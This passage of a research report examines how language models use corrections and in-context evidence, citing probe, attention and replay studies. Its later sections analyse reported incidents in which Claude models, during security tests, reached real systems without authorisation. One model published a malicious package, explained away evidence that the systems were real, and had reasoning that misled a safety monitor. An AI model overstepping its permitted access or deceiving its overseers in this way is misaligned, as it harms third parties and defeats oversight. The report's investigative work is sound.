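*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding with inputs of increasing length. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, though the input remained well within their claimed context lengths. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question, so distance from the question does not explain it. A model can therefore pass every recitation check and still use the information much worse in a long prompt than in a short one.

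The same study proposes recitation as a remedy, in which the model repeats the evidence it has found before solving the problem. This turns a long task into a short one. It is also another reason to keep the recitation check separate from the task, because stating the price first may make the total more accurate and so change the result that the check is meant to explain.

The form of the test also matters, because choosing between two given answers is much easier than stating the fact. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained small models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and later retrained them on the true capitals, so this correction changed the weights and not the context. Their direct test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the true and the false capital as a continuation of a sentence. In one experiment, control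 models trained only on true capitals ranked the true capital higher in 64 of 66 comparisons. When the same models wrote their own answers, only 15 of 66 began with the true capital, and 39 began with a statement about another country.

Tian and Rizoiu also built a game that requires the facts. A board shows eight cities, one of which is the capital of a given country. A program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is in a particular group of four cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule still picks the capital if one answer is wrong, and a random pick is right 12.5% of the time.

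After retraining, models that had learned false capitals preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 6.5–17.1% of games. Models that had learned true capitals from the start and went through the same retraining picked the true capital in 82.9–94.5% of games. The retraining seems to have caused the first group's poor performance in the game, because that group had scored 81.1–93.5% beforehand.

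The retrained models had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions, so their errors don't show that they knew the capitals and failed to use them. Some questions put the true and the false capital in the same group, which makes the right answer the same whichever one the model believes. The retrained models got only 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the controls. Over all questions, they answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct.

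The result comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the training data included the false statements alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained models still won 82.7% of games. One of those models could play the game but needed the true capital in its context. Stating the capital in the prompt raised the score from 43 to 55 out of 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44.

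### Acknowledging the correction and revising the answer

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied writing, planning and coding tasks in which a later message resolves an ambiguous request. In their introductory example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the model assumes a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The model may accept the correction and add some technical causes, yet keep the reassuring tone of a board paper. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether each response acknowledged the correction and whether its content changed accordingly.

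Lin and colleagues report how often responses acknowledged the correction and how often they revised the work, but not how often they did both. In coding tasks, 93.5% of responses acknowledged the correction and 86.4% revised the work, so at least 7.1% (93.5 − 86.4) and at most 13.6% (100 − 86.4) acknowledged it without revising. The last two columns of the table give these limits for each type of task.

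| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Acknowledged, not revised | Revised, not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0–5.7% | 10.3–16.0% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 3.1–6.7% | 0–3.6% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 7.1–13.6% | 0–6.5% |

Whether a model acknowledges a correction does not reliably show whether it acted on it. In coding, at least one response in 14 accepted the correction without revising the work. In writing, at least one in ten revised the text without mentioning the correction, so a tester who searched only for acknowledgements would have counted these successes as failures. Lin and colleagues suggest that code is harder to revise because an early assumption shapes its interfaces and data structures, whereas a writer can often fix a text by editing individual passages.

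A model can revise its work and still fail to meet the corrected request. In a comparison of several prompting methods, 90.7% of responses to the ordinary conversation revised the work, but only 43.2% met the corrected request. Some of those failures occurred because the tasks were hard, not because of the revision. Even in the version called "full", Pro succeeded in 54.2% of cases and Flash in 62.3%. When the ambiguous request came first and the clarification later, Pro succeeded in 42.8% of cases and Flash in 45.7%. When the clarification came first, the rates were 50.0% and 55.4%. The differences between the two orders give use contrasts of 7.2 points for Pro and 9.7 for Flash.

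In a small follow-up, an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%. The judge found no traces of the old interpretation in those responses. The instruction repeats that the correction applies but also adds guidance on how to use it, so the gain can't be attributed to presentation alone. One of the tested models did all the judging, so the study also needs repeating with other models and human judges.

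Experiments that supply or withhold feedback on an answer, another kind of correction, show how much of it a model may be failing to use. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models improve a faulty response with or without feedback on what was wrong with it. On a set of naturalistic cases, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The study concludes that smaller models benefit far more, which is true in percentage points. Relative to what remained to be fixed, however, the large model made better use of the feedback. It gained a net 19 of a possible 30 points (63%), while the small model gained 27 of 74 (36%).

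These rates do not show why 11% and 47% of the issues remained. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models resist feedback, and ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Sampling answers differently brought only modest improvements. The study does not show whether the models misunderstand the feedback, fail to follow it as an instruction, or fail to update what they treat as true. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a test that supplies the intermediate steps.

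### Drawing the consequence

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, removed such help one step at a time. They simulated organisms with a network of 20 invented genes, one hidden fault and three measurable traits. An agent could change the activity of genes, observe the effect on the traits, name the fault and then try to restore the organism to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Changing a gene further along the network can compensate for a fault without removing it, so restoring an organism does not show that the agent identified the fault.

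For 43 organisms, at least one other fault matched the initial symptoms, but an available experiment could distinguish it from the true fault. Agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions on these organisms, yet only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. To find where the agents went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues cut off a recorded session for each organism just before the diagnosis and gave the truncated record to seven models with varying amounts of help. They call their questions probes, a word that elsewhere in this report means a classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

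| What the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive experiment, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults and all their predicted results | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find a decisive result among a median of 22 experiments when they were given the predictions for each fault. Without the predictions, accuracy fell by 24 to 44 points, depending on the model. The median drop was 35 points, and it was the same when another model had written the records.

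Gogleva and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out what each explanation implies. The results fit this conclusion, but the models did not have the same information at every step. The predictions came from a simulation of the true network, which the models never saw. Nobody measured how well a perfect reasoner could predict the results from the record alone, so some of the 35 points may reflect missing information.

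Guessing also distorts the comparison between steps. When the question names two possible faults, a model that guesses is right half the time, so the lowest score of 51% is no better than chance. When the model must name the fault itself, there are roughly 40 possibilities, so guessing adds almost nothing to its score. Qwen 3.5 scored 53% with two named faults and 77% with none, so the supposedly harder question was not harder for it. The uncertainty ranges for those two scores barely overlap.

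Accuracy on decisive evidence can also hide a tendency to choose an explanation when the evidence is inconclusive. When the two faults predicted nearly the same result, the models correctly said that the experiment could not distinguish them in only 30–53% of cases. Most of the time they chose the fault with the numerically closer prediction. A test of corrections has the same weakness if every message in it is a valid correction, because a model that accepts every message will score perfectly.

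The fixed records also make it possible to test how well a model uses evidence separately from how well it collects it. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of the 43 organisms when it ran its own experiments and 37% when it read the recorded ones, almost all of which came from Opus. Opus scored 58% in both conditions. Part of GPT-4o's failure when it ran its own experiments was therefore due to the evidence it had gathered.

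A tester can apply the same method to the price list without adding information, using three prompts that all state the correction. The most helpful prompt also spells out the calculation as 10 × 14, the next says only to multiply by the current price, and the last adds no instructions. A perfect reasoner could work out the missing steps from the correction and the order, so any drop in performance between prompts measures how poorly the model uses the information, apart from the effect of the added instructions.

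### Reading a value from the model's activations

All these tests rely on a model's output. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also check whether the correction is still present there when the model answers wrongly. At each position in a text, a language model represents what it has processed as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates from layer to layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen piece of information from that list.

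Guo and colleagues trained probes on conversations in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on each conversation and recorded the final-layer hidden state h at the position where the answer begins.
2. They labelled each state with the current value of the preference, chosen from 21 candidates.
3. They adjusted the probe's weights W and b so that it gave the labelled value a high probability.
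4. They tested the probe on conversations that it had not trained on.

The probability that the probe gives to a value v is

q(v | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ᵥ

where softmax turns the 21 scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only W and b, not the language model.

When the model wrongly answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained with randomly reassigned labels gave it 3.2–6.4%, close to the one in 21 expected by chance. The current value was about 7% less readable than on correct answers, after adjustment for prompt length. These errors were evidently not caused by the update vanishing from the model's state.

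The model may not use a value that a probe can read. The probe's weights are fitted to pick out the current value, while the model computes its answer from the same hidden state with different weights, learned from other text. The numbers the probe uses may therefore have little effect on the answer. The simplest case is Wu's example of a system that stores a bit and never uses it.

A probe can also score well because of what the probe itself has learned. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied how strongly a speaker stresses each word of a sentence, on a three-level scale. A probe on Qwen3.8 27B was right for 66.7% of words, compared with 58.6% for the model's own answers without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt. The gap looks like knowledge that the model has but cannot report.

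Simple controls shrink the gap. Giving each word its most common label in the training data is correct 62.0% of the time, and the same probe on the model's first layer, which encodes words without their context, reaches 62.9%. The model's processing of context therefore adds about 4 points. A more powerful classifier reached 66.6% from random numbers assigned to each word, without using a language model.

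Guo and colleagues' test with shuffled labels rules out a probe that would score well with any labels, but the probe itself might still compute which value is current from traces of several values in the hidden state. This is less likely because their probe is linear and can do little of that computation.

### Changing the model's activations

To find out whether a model depends on what a probe reads, researchers often delete it and see whether the answers get worse. A linear probe reads along particular directions in the space of hidden states. If ŵ is such a direction with length one, the deletion is

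h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Researchers have taken a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needs the information, and a negligible drop as evidence that it does not. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is still present.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that both record the price, h = (14, 14), and the probe reads the first. Deleting that direction leaves (0, 14). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the price from the second number. If the model, like the old probe, uses the first number, its answers get much worse even though the price is still available. If it uses the second, its answers do not change even though they depend entirely on the price.

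Jiang tested small models that track simple properties of a sequence, such as how deeply its brackets are nested. In one model that tracked nesting depth, deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy on the task by almost a third, but a newly trained probe could still read the depth perfectly. In a model that tracked whether a string of binary digits contained an odd number of ones, a new probe scored 98.8% after the deletion, compared with 98.7% before.

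In a stricter test, the researcher trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes all those directions while the model runs and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the random deletions. One of them had lost only 0.02% when a single direction was deleted, so the usual test would have wrongly indicated that the model did not use the information.

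In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, the information was easiest to read several layers after the layer where deleting it did the most harm. A good probe score therefore does not identify the right layer to intervene on. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the method can miss information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

Instead of deleting the current value, Guo and colleagues changed how much weight the model gave to it. Most language models use *attention*, in which the model scores each earlier position and copies more information from positions with higher scores. If position j has score sⱼ, its share of the attention is

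aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ)

where the sum runs over all positions. The current value can have the highest score and still lose to several old ones combined. If it scores one point higher than each old value, it gets e/(e + 2) = 58% of their joint attention with two old values in the prompt, but only e/(e + 8) = 25% with eight. Nothing about the current value has changed between the two cases.

To test whether this competition causes errors, the researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed and wrote a version of each that it answered correctly. Both versions had the same values in the same positions, but in the second the earlier values belonged to a different variable. The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from the successful run into the failed one. A position's *key* is the part of attention that determines its score. Replacing the keys of the old values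 closed 49.2% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value. Replacing the key of the current value widened the gap by 21.3%. The errors therefore came more from the old values drawing attention than from how the model had stored the new one.

A repair at the point of the update may not last. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, replacing the update's key corrected 92.8% of errors when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

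The researchers also raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones just before the answer. For comparison, they left the attention scores unchanged and repeated the current value before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models.

| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Current value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
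| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

The first two columns use the same prompt, so a hint or change of wording can't explain the gains. Redirecting random parts of the attention did not produce the gains, and redirecting it towards the old values lowered accuracy. But the intervention relied on a program that had already identified the current value to determine where to direct attention. The result therefore shows that the models give the current value when their attention is shifted towards it, but not that they could have identified it themselves.

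Changing Qwen2.5-14B's attention hardly improved its performance, although repeating the value fixed almost every error. The adjustment had a fixed strength for this model but was tailored to each prompt for the other two models, so its failure does not show that attention is unimportant in Qwen2.5-14B. Repeating the value is also easier than adjusting attention, and it requires no access to the model's internals.

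### Knowledge that nobody put in the prompt

A related failure involves facts a model learned in training. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models would point out the errors in 300 false claims, presented first alone and then inside an ordinary request, such as a writing task based on the claim. The user supplies the falsehood and the correction exists only in the model's weights, so presenting the claim alone serves as a recitation check on stored knowledge.

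GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the 300 claims when they stood alone, but accepted 259 of those 289 (89.6%) when they were part of a task. The acceptance rate was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the models tested. Lack of knowledge cannot explain these failures, since the models had just corrected the same claims.

These results may instead come from an instruction in each task that discouraged unsolicited comments. A model that doesn't mention an error may be following that instruction. Chen and colleagues treat it as part of normal task framing. Running the tasks without it would show how much of the effect comes from the task itself.

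The researchers also looked inside Qwen3.5-9B and concluded that it registers the error both with and without the task. At the words of the false claim, its hidden states were almost identical in the two cases (a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), and its uncertainty about those words was closely correlated. This is weaker evidence than a probe would provide, because the same words would probably produce similar states and uncertainty even if the model had not detected the error. To show that it registers the error, the researchers would have to compare false claims with true ones and find a difference that persists inside the task.

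Intervening on the model's hidden states provides more direct evidence about behaviour. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states when it corrected a claim presented alone and when it complied with a task. Adding this difference during a task raised the model's correction rate from 0% to 58.2%, so it can evidently produce the corrections while a task is in its prompt. But only the second set of states came from prompts containing a task and its instruction, so the intervention may weaken the effect of the instruction to stay silent rather than strengthen the model's use of what it knows.

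## Incident investigations that replay edited records

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Investigators had recordings of the runs, but no runs under a different condition to compare them with. Within six weeks Anthropic gave two explanations, the first mainly about the information the models had received and the second about how they had used it.

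### Two explanations of the same incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to access.

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July. It said that the false statement in the prompts had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models pursue goals their developers did not give them. The account already mentioned two exceptions: Claude Opus 4.7 had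 recognised that its target was real and carried on, and Claude Mythos 5 had suspected that it was on the real internet but then persuaded itself otherwise.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic followed up with a longer alignment assessment on 9 September. In the assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now finds two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to discount evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

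According to the July account, the models had nothing to correct the false statement in the prompt, so the obvious fix is to seal off the test environment and describe it accurately. According to the September account, the correction was already in the context, but the models found reasons to dismiss it. If so, better prompts would not be enough, and the models need different training.

However, the correction was harder to apply than a sentence about a price. It consisted of hundreds of *tool outputs*, the text that commands and websites return to an agent, from which the model had to infer that the internet was real. Anthropic pointed out in July that security exercises often imitate real systems closely, so a realistic target is not clear evidence on its own. Even a perfect reasoner might have needed several outputs before rejecting what the prompt said.

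### Replaying a record with one change

A recording shows what a model did with the information it had, but not what it would have done with other information. *Resampling* makes that comparison possible:

1. The investigator cuts off the record just before an action of interest.
2. In a copy, the investigator edits a tool output or inserts a message.
3. The model runs many times from the original record and many times from the copy.
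4. The investigator compares how often the action follows.

If h is the record up to the cut and h′ is the edited copy, the effect of the edit on an action a is

P(a | h′) − P(a | h)

Adding a fact to the copy gives an access contrast, and moving or rewording a fact that is already there gives a use contrast.

Some of Anthropic's replays cover only the next turn and others cover several. In the longer ones, another Claude model invents the tool outputs, because the replayed model cannot be given access to the real systems again. A language model also grades whether the action occurred. Anthropic cautions that edited and invented outputs may not look like the real ones, and that the model may continue harmful behaviour already in the record. A replay from late in a session therefore tests whether the model will stop a course of action it has already begun, rather than how likely it was to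 begin it.

### The same evidence in and out of context

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The record contains 1,881 actions, and for most of it the model describes the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool output on its own to a fresh instance of the model and asking whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original reasoning, the model clearly treated only three outputs (about 1%) as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

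These figures come from different sources, a direct question and spontaneous remarks. Even if the model would have answered "real" in every silent case, the original figure would rise only to 28%, still far below 79%. Habit is harder to account for, because a model that has started to call its surroundings "the sim" may keep using the word without judging each output afresh.

The outputs shown in isolation also came without the prompt's claim that there was no internet. That claim gave a reader some reason to doubt that an output was real, though this reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated. The 79% also needs a comparison figure, because Mythos 5 might judge many outputs from a well-made simulation to be real too. Asking it the same question about outputs from a properly sealed exercise would provide that figure.

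Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it decided to upload the package, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package. Because the model also denied this when asked directly in context, the use of spontaneous remarks cannot fully explain the difference from the fresh instances. However, this question was about consequences, whereas the fresh instances had judged evidence.

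Given the same record, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when Anthropic asked an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Changing who will supposedly see the answer may change what a model reports without changing what it has concluded, so neither figure is a straightforward measure of belief.

Anthropic also ran a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 over the Mythos 5 session. The monitor flagged around 1% of the actions when the model's reasoning was included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs. The monitor was not taking part in the exercise, so a drive to finish the task cannot explain the low rate. The argument in the reasoning that everything was simulated was enough to mislead the monitor.

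Removing the reasoning sometimes helps, but it can also cause the monitor to miss harm. In the session of another model, used for internal research, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The actions and outputs alone did not trigger an alarm. Dutta and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they cleared a conversation's history.

### Hints and a plain statement

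Anthropic next edited the Mythos 5 record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. It changed or added tool outputs at action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The additions included details of genuine security certificates. Other copies of the record contained signs of a simulation instead. Each replay ran for five turns.

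At action 67, the model said that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the signs of a real system and 88% of replays with them. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays in both cases. At action 58, it acted outside the test environment in 74% to 89% of replays, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not significant.

The cues add evidence, so these are access contrasts. The contrast is 77 points for what the model said and close to zero for what it did. This resembles the result for the price-list model, which can state the new price but does not compute with it. But saying that a target *may* be real is a much weaker response than stating a price of 14. The model could notice the cue and then dismiss it.

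The answers to a further question suggest that it usually did. At the end of replays from both points, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with signs of a real system, 10% with no added signs and 3% with signs of a simulation. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap. If each starting point was used for half the replays, the 17% average means that the model acknowledged a possible effect in at most 34% of those from action 67, although it had mentioned in 88% that the target might be real. Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. The figures are also consistent with the model having considered the possibility, rejected it and acted accordingly.

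How much doubt should stop a model depends on what is at stake. Suppose p is the probability that the target is real, H is the harm if it is, and B is the benefit of finishing the exercise. A simple rule is to proceed only if

p × H < B

A cue that raises the probability that the target is real from 5% to 30% gives the model reason to report a different probability, but it changes whether the model should proceed only if the ratio of benefit to harm lies between those two values. If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the model should stop at 1%. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered the figure to 1–2% and continued. Across the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when questioned and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Even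 if its stated probabilities were sincere, it was accepting a risk that the exercise could not justify.

In another edit, Anthropic added a line to a tool output stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In replays with this line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

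The plain statement shows that Mythos 5 could act on a correction in this record. Comparing it with the certificate details does not isolate a failure to use information, because the statement is also stronger evidence. It explicitly rules out a simulation, while a realistic simulation might include convincing certificates, so a careful reasoner would also respond more to the statement. Its explicitness may have mattered as well, since a deceptive exercise could easily fake a line of text, which limits the statement's strength as evidence. A tester could hold the evidence fixed by using the same sentence in every replay and changing only its position or format.

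### A reminder at increasing distance

In the closest thing to such a test, Anthropic inserted a reminder from the user that only systems named in the task were in scope. It placed the reminder either immediately before the replay began or up to three model turns earlier.

| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
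| No reminder | 0% |

In this series, the access contrast, which compares runs with and without the reminder, is 90 points when the reminder comes last and 40 points when three turns follow it. The use contrast, which compares those two positions, is 50 points. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

The original prompts set no limits on scope, so the reminder gave the model a new instruction. The access contrast therefore does not measure the effect of a fact alone, and it cannot show that the model had failed to use a rule it already had.

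The positions also differ in more than distance. The model took a turn that comes before the reminder without having the instruction, but if the same turn comes after the reminder, the model appears in the record to have read the instruction and disobeyed it. Anthropic calls the result a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model's own continued activity overrode the reminder. Ni's replays of a model's earlier reasoning are a possible parallel, because they also made a bare correction less effective.

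The edited records with later turns also describe situations that would seldom arise in a live run. If the stopping rates in the table applied one turn after another, a model would continue for three turns after a reminder only about 2.5% of the time:

0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.025

Most live runs would have ended before the point where the last of these replays starts. The calculation uses the rates without adjustment, but a model that has ignored a reminder once may be more likely to do so again.

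The type of message just before the reply also changes. With no turns between the order and the reply, the model is answering a user who has just given an order. In the other versions, the latest message is a tool output, and the model only has to continue its work. The drop from 90% to 55% after a single turn could come from this change, from the disobedience in the record, or from the greater distance between the order and the reply.

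Testers could separate these causes by filling the intervening turns with permitted work of the same length, such as rereading the task description. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, distance alone would not be the problem. They could also end every version with the same neutral user message, so the model would always be replying to a person.

### A model that could act on the conclusion

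The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating over whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was a complete replica. The evidence was mixed, since genuine certificates pointed to a real system but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly. When separate instances saw the evidence from this period piece by piece, they judged 66% of it to be real. In its original reasoning, the model had judged 31% to be real, 24% ambiguous and 38% simulated, and had taken no position on the rest.

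This gap is smaller than the one for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic examined only the period in which the model was considering the question. That also makes the comparison better, since the original model was judging the evidence and not just mentioning it in passing. The model reached the false conclusion in 75% of replays of the deliberation, so the original result was not a one-off.

Late in the session, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously encouraging sign. Replays from the same point showed that stopping was unusual. The table gives the share of replays in which the model backed off within ten turns. For the last three rows, Anthropic wrote the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

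| Change to the record | Replays in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 14% |
| Opening that calls the situation real | 100% |
| Opening that calls the internet simulated | 0% |

The neutral opening works like matched filler. It raised the rate by 8.5 points without supplying a conclusion, so Anthropic's intervention in the reasoning had a small effect of its own. The opening that called the situation real raised the rate by another 86 points. The model always acted on the right conclusion once it was in the reasoning, so most of the failures occurred earlier, when the model had to draw that conclusion from the evidence.

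A 5.5% rate of stopping within ten turns does not show how long the attack would have lasted. If each stretch of ten turns were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. If the same features of the record kept it going in every stretch, the rate of stopping within 100 turns could stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

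The option to give up also affected the model's behavior. In another set of replays, the instructions allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty if it explained why. The model gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline, and in 40% within ten turns of the deliberation about the internet. These instructions gave the model an alternative to attacking something, but no evidence about what was real. The alternative cause in the warehouse fire experiments may have helped readers in a similar way.

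When Anthropic gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for a simulated one. The evidence corrected the model's false belief without changing the goal that had made that belief convenient.

### A model that needed a different correction

Opus 4.7 already had the information that its target was real. It had come across a company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and in its reasoning it described the users as real people. When asked follow-up questions, it called the company real in 89% of answers, but said in 75% that it had permission to access the system.

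Anthropic's edits produced a matching pattern. One added a registration record showing the company had existed for years. Another added a banner from the company's system saying access was not permitted, and a third added a stronger prohibition from the user.

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | More intrusive action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% |
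| Banner prohibiting access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| User's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real. The certificates in the Mythos 5 record also made almost no difference, but for another reason.

The website banner and the user's note both prohibit the model from accessing the system, but they differ in source, placement and force. The model still acted on the real system in 22.9% of replays with the banner and in none with the note. A model may reasonably give more weight to the user than to a website banner, but that does not excuse the actions it took despite the banner, because a perfect reasoner who accepted either message would have left the system alone.

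The original session contained enough information to raise the question of permission, but Opus 4.7 asked about ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays of its key decisions. When Anthropic then asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. The model could draw the right conclusion, although the question strongly hinted at it.

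### What an edit can establish about a cause

A claim about what a model believed often suggests what it would have done had it believed something else. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Would This Change Your Answer?* about statements such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate". Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate.

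Anthropic's July account contained a prediction of this kind. If Mythos 5 attacked because it honestly believed it was in a simulation, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. The plain statement did stop the original action, as predicted. The account does not explain why so much evidence failed to correct the belief during the session.

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to test explanations of ordinary model behaviour in this way. It samples 30 responses to a prompt, and an investigator model looks for something unexpected in them. The investigator proposes a cause, runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function had misleading parameter names.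 The system can test this explanation by renaming the parameters and checking whether the error disappears.

The researchers treat the measured effect of an edit as established, but not the explanation for it, which may be partly wrong or leave out important details. The same distinction applies to Mythos 5. Anthropic measured what happened when it inserted a sentence about a live host. Whether the model had sincerely believed in the simulation or used it as an excuse is a matter of interpretation, because both predict that it would stop once the sentence made the simulation story untenable.

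An edit can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. If the internal research model misread the evidence because that gave it a reason to continue, offering it a way to quit should make it more likely to recognise the internet as real. If it only misunderstood the certificates, the offer should not change its reading. Anthropic tested this option and measured whether the model gave up. Counting how often the model still concluded that the internet was simulated would show whether the option also changed its reading of the evidence.

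Tools that read a model's activations cannot yet replace replaying an edited record. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a specific edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included the relevant feature and the behaviour, both of which were already visible, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

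One of the three tools was a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description. Anthropic used the same kind of tool on the Mythos 5 record. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's description contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the descriptions can include false details. As with probes, the model may not have used the information that the tool reads from its activations.

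Replaying one record with several models shows how their behavior differs when they have the same information. At action 67, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5. A lack of information cannot explain why Mythos 5 did worse. However, the comparison is biased against Mythos 5, because Anthropic chose the record for that model's bad behavior and only Mythos 5 was continuing its own text. On the internal research model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined.

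The results at action 67 also show why rates from different experiments are not interchangeable. Mythos 5 proceeded on the next turn in about 77% of these replays, but acted outside the test environment in about 45% of the five-turn replays used to test realism cues. The experiments evidently counted different things as an action. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. Many replays of one record are also repeated observations of a single incident, so they provide little evidence of how often such incidents occur.

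For a broader estimate, Anthropic built simulated exercises that the models ran from the beginning. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These runs avoid the influence of an earlier record and can show what a model is willing to do in a simulation. But because a model that calls them simulated is correct, they cannot show how it handles evidence that a supposed simulation is real.

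### Outside investigations

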